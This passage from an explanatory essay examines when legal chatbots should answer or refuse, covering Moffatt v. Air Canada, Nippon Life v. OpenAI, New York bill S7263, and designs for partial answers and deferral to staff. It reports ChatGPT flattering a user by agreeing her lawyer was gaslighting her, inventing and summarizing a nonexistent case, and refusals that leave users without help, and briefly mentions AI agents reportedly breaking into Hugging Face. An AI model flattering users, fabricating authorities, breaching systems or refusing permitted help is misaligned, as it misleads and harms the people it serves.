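The *Restatement*'s rule on careless help covers physical harm, but the tenant would mostly lose money and a lease. Her more natural claim would be negligent misrepresentation, in which a business carelessly gives out false information and someone who reasonably relies on it loses money. A refusal contains no false information, so it can't support this claim. If the chatbot gave a wrong answer, she would still have to show that it was reasonable to rely on it despite its warning and that she would have kept her home if it had told her the truth, and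 few lawyers would take such a case for one month's rent.

A contract can change this. If a company charges $50 to prepare a reply to an eviction suit and its software then abstains, the customer can at least demand the money back. Providers of free chatbots rarely promise anything that specific.

Both sides in a lawsuit have a reason to argue over whether the AI provider acted or failed to act. A woman suing over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it, which would be an action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no obligation to alert anyone, which describes a failure to act. That argument is harder to make in the case described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, where parents allege that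 ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that was keeping her alive. Their complaint is about an answer ChatGPT gave, and they would have had no similar claim if it had declined to write the schedule.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a small Canadian case decided in February 2024, a company could not escape liability by blaming its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. When Air Canada refused to pay the difference, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

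The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

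The decision binds no other court, and it concerns a company's statements about its own fares. Other courts would probably also reject the argument that a chatbot is a separate entity, but the finding that a customer need not double-check its answers may not apply to a general chatbot. A general chatbot that explains Florida's eviction law isn't describing its owner's product, and its owner has usually told users to check what it writes.

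If the chatbot had declined to answer and linked to the fare page, Moffatt would have lost a minute and Air Canada would have owed nothing. No single page would answer the tenant's question, because the answer depends on a statute, a court form and the wording of her notice.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The most closely watched American case is about an answer that allegedly harmed the user's opponent. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. In its complaint (2026), the insurer gives the following account, which no court has yet tested.

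Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon for ending her disability benefits. In a January 2024 settlement, Nippon paid her and she gave up all claims connected with the benefits. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he explained why she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She fired her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case.

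The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had begun a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon alleges that she filed dozens of motions, notices and requests across the two cases, all drafted with ChatGPT's help. One cited a court decision that does not exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the decision, it produced a summary.

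Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000. It wants that sum back, another $10 million in punitive damages, and an order permanently banning OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. It relies on three legal theories:

| Theory | What Nippon has to show | How it tries to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of a valid contract and intentionally, without justification, got someone to break it, causing a loss | Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, and ChatGPT wrote the motion that broke it |
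| Abuse of process | Someone used court procedures improperly and for an ulterior motive, and OpenAI helped | Dela Torre wanted revenge, and could not have filed so much without ChatGPT |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practiced law in Illinois without a license | ChatGPT gave legal advice and drafted court papers |

All three require OpenAI to have done something. Nippon could not have used any of them if ChatGPT had refused to help.

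OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. RTÉ quotes the company describing ChatGPT as a "research aid that advances access to justice in courts". OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT in doing so, and that the judge in her own cases was the right person to deal with bad arguments. Many people are in her position. According to *GPT, Esquire*, people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025.

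On the licensing claim, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argued that text-predicting software cannot have the knowledge and intent that the other two claims require.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that ChatGPT can give legal advice. These positions are more compatible than Kalish suggests, because a product can help people without intending anything, as a book of court forms does. OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT has any legal skill is less convincing, because it is hard to reconcile with a product that drafts motions on request.

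In its reply, Nippon focuses on OpenAI rather than ChatGPT. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed its intent in how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon has since pointed the court to OpenAI's own account of the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which describes them as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That account does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's settlement, and the interference claim seems to require such knowledge.

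The licensing claim doesn't depend on intent in the same way, but it has other problems. Kalish explains that one Illinois statute, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practicing law, and another, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. The second looks like the better fit for OpenAI, but Nippon sued under the first. In the passage Nippon quotes, the penalty for unlicensed practice is contempt of court, which suits Nippon's request for a ban better than its request for $300,000.

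In the first half of the 19th century, some states let almost anyone practice law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842. States that did restrict legal practice often said they aimed to protect the client. The Illinois Supreme Court explained in 1841 that its rule protected the client from the ignorance of "pretenders". Under that reasoning, the person to protect would be Dela Torre, who received ChatGPT's help, but she isn't suing.

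The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, with OpenAI's motion apparently undecided.

Dela Torre's situation was nearly the reverse of the tenant's. She already had a lawyer's answer, and the judge later agreed with it. If a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than the user's other source, ChatGPT should have answered her only if it was more reliable than a lawyer who had worked on the settlement she was asking about. A correct answer would have protected Nippon as well as a refusal, and perhaps better, since Dela Torre might have responded to a refusal by asking another chatbot. Yet the ban Nippon is asking the court for would apply to everyone in Illinois, including tenants who have no lawyer to ask.

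### New York's Senate Bill S7263

Nippon has to apply laws written for people to an AI company, while legislators in New York tried to write a rule specifically for chatbots. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), in April 2025.

The bill's original text barred the "proprietor" of a chatbot from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The rule covered law, medicine and a range of other licensed work. The bill did not define "substantive", and its phrase "if taken by a natural person" grammatically fits actions better than advice. Commentators sensibly read the phrase as applying to both, because otherwise the bill would have banned every substantive reply on any subject.

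The test is easiest to apply at the extremes. A court clerk can explain the tenant's deadline and the rent deposit without practicing law, so a chatbot could have done so too. The original bill therefore did not require the bare refusal. Telling her that her notice was invalid and that she should rely on this in court looks much more like practicing law. Cases in between are harder. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, warned in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) that the test could stop a chatbot from summarizing a lease clause.

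A *proprietor* was anyone who owned, operated or deployed a chatbot, except a developer that only licensed its technology to someone who did. OpenAI operates ChatGPT itself, so it would have been the proprietor when the tenant used ChatGPT. It would have been exempt if she had used a landlord–tenant website that licensed its model, and a small website would then have carried the risk of errors made by a much larger company's model. The lawyer Oliver Roberts is therefore only partly right when he objects, in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), that the exception covered the developers of leading models "such as ChatGPT".

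The bill would have let anyone harmed by a violation sue for actual damages, and for legal fees if the violation was willful. It gave this right to "a person", not only to users, so an opponent in Nippon's position might have tried to use it. A person with no actual damages could have recovered nothing, although the CTA complained that plaintiffs would not have to prove actual harm.

Under the bill, a proprietor could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. The clause did not mention notices that a chatbot isn't a lawyer, but nothing in the bill made those a defense either, since liability depended on the content of the reply. Licensing law generally treats people the same way. Someone who says "I'm not a lawyer" and then advises a neighbor on her lawsuit for a fee has still practiced law.

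### The sponsors, the critics and the rewrite

Gonzalez (2026) argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that her bill applied an existing standard to a new product. She wrote that a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone ill with bad advice is criminally liable, and that chatbots have given users false medical license numbers. She also wrote that the bill left people free to ask a chatbot for general information and advice, as long as the chatbot didn't pose as a licensed professional.

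Neither the bill's text nor the sponsors' memo contained that proviso. Yolin's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026) quotes the memo as aiming to ensure that professional advice is given "only by human professionals". A chatbot that introduced itself as software and never claimed a license could still have broken the rule. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* made this its main objection and asked the sponsors to ban impersonation instead. The *Memorandum in Support* (2026) from the New York State Bar Association's AI committee backed the bill but warned that covering so many professions at once could discourage legitimate uses of AI.

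The critics largely got what they wanted. On May 26, 2026, the New York State Senate replaced the central rule:

| | Original text | Amended text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must not do | Permit a substantive reply that would be unlicensed practice | Knowingly permit the chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who can take it to court | Any person with actual damages | The state attorney general |
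| What it could pay | Damages, plus legal fees if willful | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Telling users it is a chatbot | No defense | No defense |
| User deliberately gets around the safeguards | No exception | The company is not liable |

The amendment changes who would bear the cost of a mistake. Under the original text, a provider would have paid for some wrong answers, which gave it a reason to refuse. Under the amended text, it can comply by making sure its chatbot never poses as a lawyer, and then answer the tenant freely. But if she loses the apartment because of that answer, the bill gives her no claim for damages. The text still doesn't define "impersonate", so an aggressive attorney general might argue that a chatbot can impersonate a lawyer by writing like one, even if it never claims to be one.

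S7263 had not become law as of early December 2026. A committee passed the original version 6–0 in February, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical*. The amended bill went to the Rules Committee on June 5, the last Senate action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), which shows no vote by the full Senate. The matching Assembly bill had reached the stage before a final vote. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of the year, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

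The chatbot law that Governor Kathy Hochul did sign, on October 28, restricts how companion chatbots behave with children, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026) announced a federal proposal that also targets impersonation.

### What providers put in their terms

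Providers try to limit their risk by contract. OpenAI told the court in the Nippon case that its users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Those terms might weaken a claim by Dela Torre, but they are not a direct defense to a claim by an opponent such as Nippon, which never agreed to them.

Since October 29, 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, including legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Nippon treats this change as an admission. It alleges that OpenAI knew people were getting legal help from ChatGPT and did nothing to prohibit it until then.

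The change was smaller than Nippon suggests. OpenAI's earlier policies already had a similar restriction for developers building products on its models. The first version of its *Model Spec*, from May 2024, directed models to give legal information instead of regulated advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, wrote a few days after the October change that the models' behavior had not changed. Nippon's own complaint, filed four months later, alleges that ChatGPT provides legal services to any user who requests them.

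The policy restricts what users may do, but the model still answers. The company therefore keeps customers that a refusal would drive away, and if an answer turns out to be wrong, it can point out that the user had agreed not to ask for tailored advice. A tenant who has never read the policy carries the risk. The exception in the amended S7263 for users who get around a company's terms could reinforce this, though a tenant who asks about her eviction can hardly be "intentionally circumventing" terms she doesn't know about.

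Under Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, a business that uses the company's models to give consumers legal guidance must have a qualified professional review the output first. The business therefore has to pay for the review or drop the service.

### Rules that make answering safer

Some states, including Texas, have reduced the legal risk of answering. In January 1999, a federal judge in Texas ruled that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to practicing law without a license, and banned its sale in the state. Within months, the legislature changed the law so that selling legal software is not the practice of law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban.

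A disclaimer can thus protect a provider in Texas, which it could not have done under either version of S7263. The Texas exemption may not cover a chatbot that writes new advice for each user, since the legislature had form-filling programs in mind. The Business Council asked New York for a similar safe harbor for AI products that identify themselves as AI, don't claim to be licensed, and refer users to a professional for definitive advice, but the amended bill doesn't include one.

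Utah and Arizona changed who may sell legal services. Since 2020, the Utah Supreme Court has run a program in which approved companies can offer services, including software-based ones, that licensing rules would otherwise forbid. In return, the companies report to a regulator that monitors harm to customers. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, and it licenses paraprofessionals to handle some kinds of cases on their own. Arizona's firms still need lawyers or these paraprofessionals to do the legal work, so the reform makes it easier to fund an AI legal service but does not license a chatbot to give advice.

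These rules deal with licensing. A careless provider can still be sued for negligence, and none of the rules requires a provider to answer anyone.

### Whether liability makes providers refuse more

Several lawyers expected S7263 to make chatbots less useful. Roberts wrote that providers would probably disable or limit features close to legal help, and that this would hurt people without lawyers most. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* said providers might tightly filter legal and health uses or abandon them. The CTA expected the bill to deter companies from developing such tools at all. These are predictions about the original text, which never took effect, and none of the three names a provider that has withdrawn a legal feature. The CTA also represents companies that the bill would have exposed to lawsuits.

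The reasoning behind the predictions is sound, and surprisingly few lawsuits are enough to change what a provider does. In the earlier example, the provider answered 400 of the 1,000 questions, but would have declined them all if it had to pay for every error. If only one in 100 harmed users sues and recovers the full $3,000 loss, an error costs the provider $130 on average instead of $100, and it still answers those 400. If more than one in 30 does, an error costs it more than $200 on average, and it does better to decline every question, since a refusal costs it only $1.

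That result depends on refusals costing the provider almost nothing, but a subscriber who keeps being told to consult an attorney may switch to a competing chatbot. If each refusal cost the provider $20 in lost business, the provider would go on answering those 400 questions even if every harmed user recovered the full $3,000.

Providers' behavior fits the second account better. OpenAI rewrote its terms in 2025, but its models kept answering legal questions. In response to a lawsuit that seeks a statewide ban on its legal help, the company told the court that such help is good for access to justice. The share of federal complaints with signs of AI drafting also kept rising into 2026, which would be surprising if the main chatbots had begun refusing to help draft them.

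This evidence is thin because it comes mostly from one company and includes no count of refusals. Chatbots refuse some legal work on policy grounds. Some models, for example, declined to prepare what looked like a real person's tax return. But a provider could have many reasons for this kind of policy, including privacy and its reputation, and nobody seems to have traced such a policy to a particular liability risk.

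Researchers could test the claim by having users in different states ask the same model identical questions before and after a law takes effect. They could already study questions about mental health this way, since the New York bar committee's memorandum lists 2025 measures on AI in mental health care in Nevada, Utah and Illinois. If a chatbot began refusing questions about depression from users in Illinois but not from users in Indiana, the Illinois law would be the likely cause. For eviction questions, researchers would have to wait until a state passes a law like the first version of S7263.

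## What a system can give instead of a bare refusal

Even if a provider fears a lawsuit, its chatbot can do more than tell a tenant to consult an attorney. Without ruling on her defense, it could ask her for a missing fact, answer only the part it is sure of, explain how courts disagree, or give her the deadline and a step that protects her whether or not the defense succeeds. Those replies cost almost nothing to produce. The chatbot could also pass her question to a person, but that works only if the person has time. Courts and charities that run legal chatbots have published very little about what happens to the people they send elsewhere.

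### What legal experts want from a chatbot

Cheong and colleagues consulted their 20 legal experts in seven online workshops in August 2023. The experts were 12 lawyers, four law teachers, three law students and a researcher. Cheong's team had collected 33 realistic questions, some from Reddit's legal advice forum, on matters such as housing, divorce and criminal charges. The experts in each workshop saw 20 of these, along with sample replies in seven styles, which ranged from a content warning or flat refusal to a recommended action. Each expert picked two to four questions, chose or wrote the best reply, and noted what had influenced the choice. The group then argued about these choices for half an hour.

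The experts raised 25 considerations. Nine concern the user, such as location and what help they can afford; nine concern the question, such as how much is at stake; five concern the AI system, such as its accuracy; and two concern the effects on the user and on other people. The study doesn't establish how any of these should change a reply, so a developer can use the list as a reminder of what to consider, but not as a policy.

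None of the experts voted for the content warning, and few voted for recommending an action. Most votes went to replies that gave information or helped the user work through the question. Experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored replies.

The experts disagreed most about where information ends and opinion begins. American law students learn to analyze a problem by identifying the issue, stating the rule, applying it to the facts and drawing a conclusion. Cheong and colleagues treat the issue and the rule as information, and the application and conclusion as opinion. On that view, a chatbot could tell the tenant what a valid notice must contain but not whether hers is valid. One expert thought that even narrowing down the facts took legal judgment: "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer." A few opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions.

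These are the views of 20 people, nearly all in the United States, about the chatbots of 2023. The workshops included nobody who would have borne the consequences of the replies. A tenant with no lawyer might well prefer an answer about their case that is probably right to a careful list of rules, and lawyers have a professional interest in being the only ones who give such answers.

### Asking for the missing fact

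The idea the experts discussed most was to have the chatbot ask questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. It might reply to the tenant, "Which state are you in, and what exactly does the notice say? If you have received court papers, on what day did you get them?" She hadn't mentioned court papers, but if she has received any, the date matters more than anything else she could add.

The invented costs used earlier show how much a chatbot can save a user by asking one question. Suppose it has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly without knowing her state. If she has no lawyer, an answer then costs her $1,800 on average, and a refusal costs her $1,500 if she would do nothing after it. If learning the state raises the chance to 93 percent, the average cost of an answer falls to $210. Even if one user in ten leaves instead of replying, and so loses $1,500, the average across all users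 is $339.

Some users may leave each time a chatbot asks a question. If one in ten of the remaining users leaves at each question, only 59 percent remain after five. The chatbot should therefore ask only for facts that could change its reply.

Questions also draw out private information. Several of the experts warned that a conversation with a chatbot lacks the legal protection of one with a lawyer, so an opponent could obtain it through a court. Asking the tenant to copy out the notice carries little risk because her landlord wrote it, but if the system asks why she fell behind on the rent, she might admit something the landlord's lawyer could use.

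### Answering the part that is settled

Suppose the chatbot now has her location, Florida. It assigns a 95 percent probability to its answer about the deadline and the rent deposit, but only 60 percent to its answer that the flaw gives her a defense. If the two are independent, a reply covering both has a 57 percent chance of being entirely right. A system with a 90 percent threshold for the whole reply would refuse and withhold the deadline, even though that part meets the threshold on its own.

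A system gives a better reply if it applies the threshold to each part separately: "You have five days, not counting weekends and legal holidays, to file your reasons with the court clerk and deposit the rent your landlord claims. I can't tell whether the flaw in your notice is a defense, but you may still have one."

People may mistake a partial answer for a complete one, as Joan Togstad did with her lawyer's opinion. Stacey Marz, who runs Alaska's court system, had the same worry when her staff built a chatbot. People who act on incomplete information "really could suffer harm", she told NBC News (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026). The risk is real, but how serious it is depends on what the reply leaves out. The tenant could lose her home if the reply left out the deposit, but the reply above leaves out only the verdict and gives her time to get one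 elsewhere. A chatbot that answers in parts should therefore start with whatever could lose the case soonest.

The system should also say what is missing from its answer. A general warning that AI can make mistakes appears on good and bad answers alike, so it can't help users decide which to doubt, and they learn to skip it. With a specific statement such as "I can't tell whether the flaw is a defense", the user knows what they still have to ask somebody.

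### Setting out competing readings

Sometimes the chatbot can't answer the remaining part because the courts haven't settled it. If two Florida appeals courts disagreed about small errors in a notice, it could reply: "One court treats any error as a defense. Another requires the tenant to show that the error misled her. No higher court has decided between them."

Nanda and colleagues use a case of this kind to illustrate their three proposed types of output. A research group collects genetic material from sea life, partly in one country's waters and partly on the high seas, with the help of an Indigenous community's knowledge. The group publishes the genetic data, and a company later uses it to develop a product. Someone then asks who must share what with whom.

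- Part of this has a *determinate answer*. A recent treaty on the high seas clearly requires its member states to give notice before collection and to see that the data go into public repositories.
- On the community's share of the benefits, the system presents *competing obligations*. An older agreement, the Nagoya Protocol, requires benefits to go to communities whose knowledge was used, but it doesn't extend to the high seas. The newer treaty does, and it leaves open how its own sharing rules fit with the older ones.
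- The system also *acknowledges incompleteness*, because its search may have missed a relevant rule.

A retrieval test in the paper shows why that last output is needed. The best of four models found only 53 percent of the treaty provisions relevant to a set of 15 questions. It most often missed duties that depend on several conditions at once, which a non-expert is least likely to know about.

A system can't calculate what share of the right provisions it has missed without an expert's list of them, but it can follow cross-references. If a provision it found refers to another that it didn't retrieve, it can flag the gap. Similarly, if an eviction tool's search returns a court's page on defenses but not the deposit rule that page links to, the tool could follow the link and fetch the rule.

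The paper illustrates the three outputs but does not test whether a system can sort questions among them or whether readers understand the result. A government lawyer could argue either reading of the treaties, but the tenant can't choose between two appeals courts by Monday. She needs something she can do whichever court is right.

### Giving the deadline and a safe step

The chatbot can tell the tenant how to meet the court's requirements on time without resolving whether the notice is valid: "Whatever a judge decides about the notice, a tenant who wants to keep this defense must file her reasons and deposit the claimed rent by Monday. If the amount is wrong, she can instead file a motion by Monday asking the court to set it." She can then still challenge the notice if it is flawed, and if it is valid, she has deposited money that her landlord says she owes anyway.

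This reply also works better than a warning for users who ignore warnings, because someone who skips every caveat but files on Monday is still protected.

Court staff could give the same reply, because it states a rule and doesn't recommend a strategy.

When the date of a deadline is uncertain, the chatbot should give the earliest one it could be. If it isn't sure whether a holiday extends the tenant's time to Tuesday, telling her Monday leaves her one less day to prepare, but wrongly telling her Tuesday could make her lose the apartment. A tenant who has already missed the earlier date could give up, so the reply should also tell her to call the clerk at once if that date has passed.

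Some people have no safe step. If the tenant agrees that she owes the full amount but doesn't have the money, she can't make the deposit and can't honestly dispute the sum. She needs a person to look at her case that week.

### Handing the question to a person

A real deferral would read something like this: "I have sent your question to the legal aid office, marked with Monday's deadline. A staff member will call you by Wednesday evening. If nobody calls, file by Monday anyway." The office must have agreed to this and have someone free to call.

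Chow's rule sends people the questions the software is least sure of, without considering whether anybody can take them. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add two things: an estimate of how likely each person is to get a given case right, and a limit on how many cases each can handle. Their software estimates *P*(*i*, *a*), the probability that case *i* ends correctly if it goes to *a*, which can be the software itself or any member of staff. Let *A*(*i*, *a*) be 1 if the case goes there and 0 otherwise. The software then looks for the assignment that makes this total as large as possible:

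Σ *P*(*i*, *a*) × *A*(*i*, *a*)

Every case must go to exactly one place, and nobody may receive more cases than they have time for. When training the models that produce the estimates, the researchers give more weight to cases where a mistake would be more serious.

A small invented example shows why this matters. A legal aid worker has time for one more question:

| Question | At stake | Software is right | Worker is right | Expected saving if the worker takes it |
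|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty washing machine | $500 | 60% | 95% | $175 |
| Eviction | $3,000 | 80% | 97% | $510 |

A system that looked only at its own confidence would hand over the washing machine.

Alves and colleagues tested the method on a million artificial bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. Fraud review differs from legal help because software can still accept or reject an application that no analyst has time for, while a legal chatbot that has abstained has no fallback.

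They also set each analyst's limit per batch of cases, such as a day's work, because a load that is balanced over a month can still be too heavy on a given day. An office with free hours at the end of the month can't use them for a tenant whose deadline is this Monday.

### When the staff hours do not exist

Suppose a legal chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month and declines 20 percent of them. If staff spend 30 minutes on each of those 2,000 questions, they need 1,000 hours a month, which is more than six people working full time. If the office has only 250 hours, it can handle 500 questions, and the people who asked the other 1,500 get no help.

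If the service receiving the referrals keeps a waiting list, the list holds three months of work by the end of the first month. Someone with a five-day deadline who joins it has in effect been refused, and she may stop looking for help elsewhere while she waits. The chatbot would still record 2,000 referrals.

The cheaper replies reduce the load before it reaches the staff. Here the chatbot first asks for missing facts, which lets it answer a quarter of the questions it would have declined, and then sends staff a summary that halves their time:

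| | Questions for staff | Hours needed | People left out with 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every declined question goes to staff | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chatbot asks for missing facts | 1,500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| It also sends staff a summary | 1,500 | 375 | 500 |

Hiring more staff might still be the better value. If doing nothing costs each of the original 1,500 people $1,500, together they lose $2.25 million a month. Paying staff $50 an hour to cover the missing 750 hours would cost $37,500. But the users bear the losses, and whoever pays the staff doesn't gain from preventing them.

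Staffing also changes the right threshold. If staff could take everyone, a refusal would cost only $25 of their time, and with an error costing $3,000 the threshold would be about 0.99. If they can take only one person in four and the rest do nothing, a refusal costs $1,125 on average and the threshold falls to about 0.63. An understaffed service that uses the same threshold as a well-staffed one will harm its users. It will also send more questions to its few staff, further reducing each user's chance of reaching one.

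Chatbots are unlikely to eliminate demand for those people. In JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a British survey, 233 of the 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had discussed it with a chatbot. They were more likely than others to seek further help from the charity Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026). The chatbots may not have caused this, since people who look for help in one place often look in several.

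### Assistants run by courts and charities

Alaska's courts released a chatbot called AVA in January 2026. It covers only probate, the process of passing on a dead person's property. Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* lists what the chatbot won't do, including giving legal advice, predicting outcomes and reviewing forms. AVA draws only on the court's own web pages and links to them in every answer, and the court tells users to check those pages. People with other kinds of problems are referred to more web pages.

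The project was supposed to take three months but took well over a year. The team had wanted AVA to do what the staff of the court's self-help center do, but gave up that goal because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. Computing was cheap, at about 11 cents for 20 questions in one setup, or about $55 for 10,000. But grading the answers to the team's 91 test questions took too long, so the team cut the list to 16, or to 15 according to the *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). That is too few to estimate an error rate, and the court doesn't seem to have published one. The court keeps transcripts and may let outsiders audit them, so someone could count the refusals.

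People's Law School, a charity in the Canadian province of British Columbia, has published more about its chatbot, Beagle+. In People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025), three lawyers graded answers to 42 difficult questions from real people. An answer was safe if it was accurate on points affecting someone's rights or next steps, and valuable if it helped them act. These are four of the seven versions they tested in late 2023:

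| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Very valuable | Valuable | Not valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, first instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 | 30 | 11 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 10 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 10 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third instructions | 41 | 1 | 25 | 14 | 3 |

The versions in the second and last rows were equally safe, but the last gave 25 very valuable answers and the second gave one. A team that measured only safety would have seen no reason to continue after the second version. The third set of instructions told the chatbot to link to its sources and write at a 13-year-old's reading level, and the last version also used a newer model.

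One of the 42 answers was unsafe, so the true rate of unsafe answers on such questions could be as high as about 13 percent. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that Beagle+ is 99 percent accurate in legal conversations but doesn't explain how this was measured. Both figures may be right, since ordinary questions are easier than the ones in the test.

Seventeen of the 42 questions had no answer on the charity's websites, which makes the set a good test of abstention. But the published totals don't separate out those questions or count refusals. In one trial described in Open Law Lab's *Beagle+ AI legal help chatbot*, the chatbot answered a question about a landlord who wouldn't make repairs with steps to take, organizations to contact and a sample letter. Nobody seems to have published how often such referrals lead to help.

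Citizens Advice avoids the handover problem by having clients talk to an adviser, who puts their questions to an AI tool called Caddy. Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources, and a supervisor approves it before the adviser uses it, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy an AI support tool for advisor teams* (2025). If Caddy has no answer, the adviser, who is already talking to the client, has to search for one.

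Many people would like that arrangement. New Law Journal reports that consumers wanted human oversight "at all times" in research for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales. But spending half an hour of human time on each of the 10,000 questions a month would take 5,000 hours, and Caddy can help only the people who get through to an adviser.

Some American courts are trying a portal that uses less staff time. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes the portal, which the nonprofit Free Law Project is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can ask an AI assistant or follow a fixed series of buttons, and both use the same court-approved content. The buttons still work if the assistant can't answer, and they might even help the kind of person Frank has in mind, who arrives with the wrong form and a hearing in twenty minutes.

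### Referrals to the wrong place

A chatbot can also get referrals wrong. When testers asked an early version of AVA where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* invites the public to report AI systems' errors on legal questions, including invented organizations and hotlines.

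Real firms can be bad referrals too. *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms* (So, 2026) describes a warning that the charity Blind Justice UK published in September 2026. The charity's founder, Edward Romain, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the best property lawyers in the English city of Doncaster. All three put the same firm first, which the solicitors' regulator had penalized. For the town of Maidenhead, Claude recommended a firm that the regulator had shut down seven months earlier. The chatbots relied on reviews and Google listings. They reported disciplinary records when Romain asked for them, but few people looking for a lawyer would think to ask.

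A handful of searches can't show how often this happens, but the failure is easy to fix because the correct information exists and the chatbots could find it. Blind Justice UK wants developers to make chatbots check the regulator's register before recommending a firm, and wants the regulator to publish its sanctions in a form that software can read. A chatbot could also name a legal aid office instead of a particular lawyer, as court staff do. A provider can check a short list of offices every month, including whether they are taking new cases.

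Even a correct referral doesn't help a user who can't act on it. Two experts in the 2023 workshops made this point about advice that assumes money or transport the person doesn't have. The reply to the tenant should name an office that handles Jacksonville evictions for free, give its opening hours, and explain what to do if it turns her away. A chatbot that keeps in touch with its users could ask her a week later whether anyone had helped, and count the referral as a success only if she says yes.

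## Competing rules for deciding when a system should refuse

Better referrals make refusals less harmful, but somebody still has to decide how confident a system must be before it answers. A provider could promise all its users the same accuracy, minimize their total losses, or equalize error or refusal rates across groups. It could give priority to people with the worst alternatives, or let each user choose. A legislature could also make the provider pay for the losses and let it set the threshold.

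This comparison of the six rules uses the earlier 1,000 questions and assumes that half of the users can pay a lawyer $300 after a refusal. The other half would do nothing, which would cost them $1,500. A wrong answer would cost any user $3,000, and both halves ask equally hard questions.

| Threshold | Total loss | Average loss without a lawyer | Average loss with a lawyer | Share of answers that are wrong |
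|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for everyone | $546,000 | $906 | $186 | 0.5% |
| 0.90 for everyone | $339,000 | $519 | $159 | 3.3% |
| 0.50 for everyone | $339,000 | $399 | $279 | 9.2% |
| Never refuse | $459,000 | $459 | $459 | 15.3% |
| 0.50 without a lawyer, 0.90 with one | $279,000 | $399 | $159 | 9.2% without, 3.3% with |

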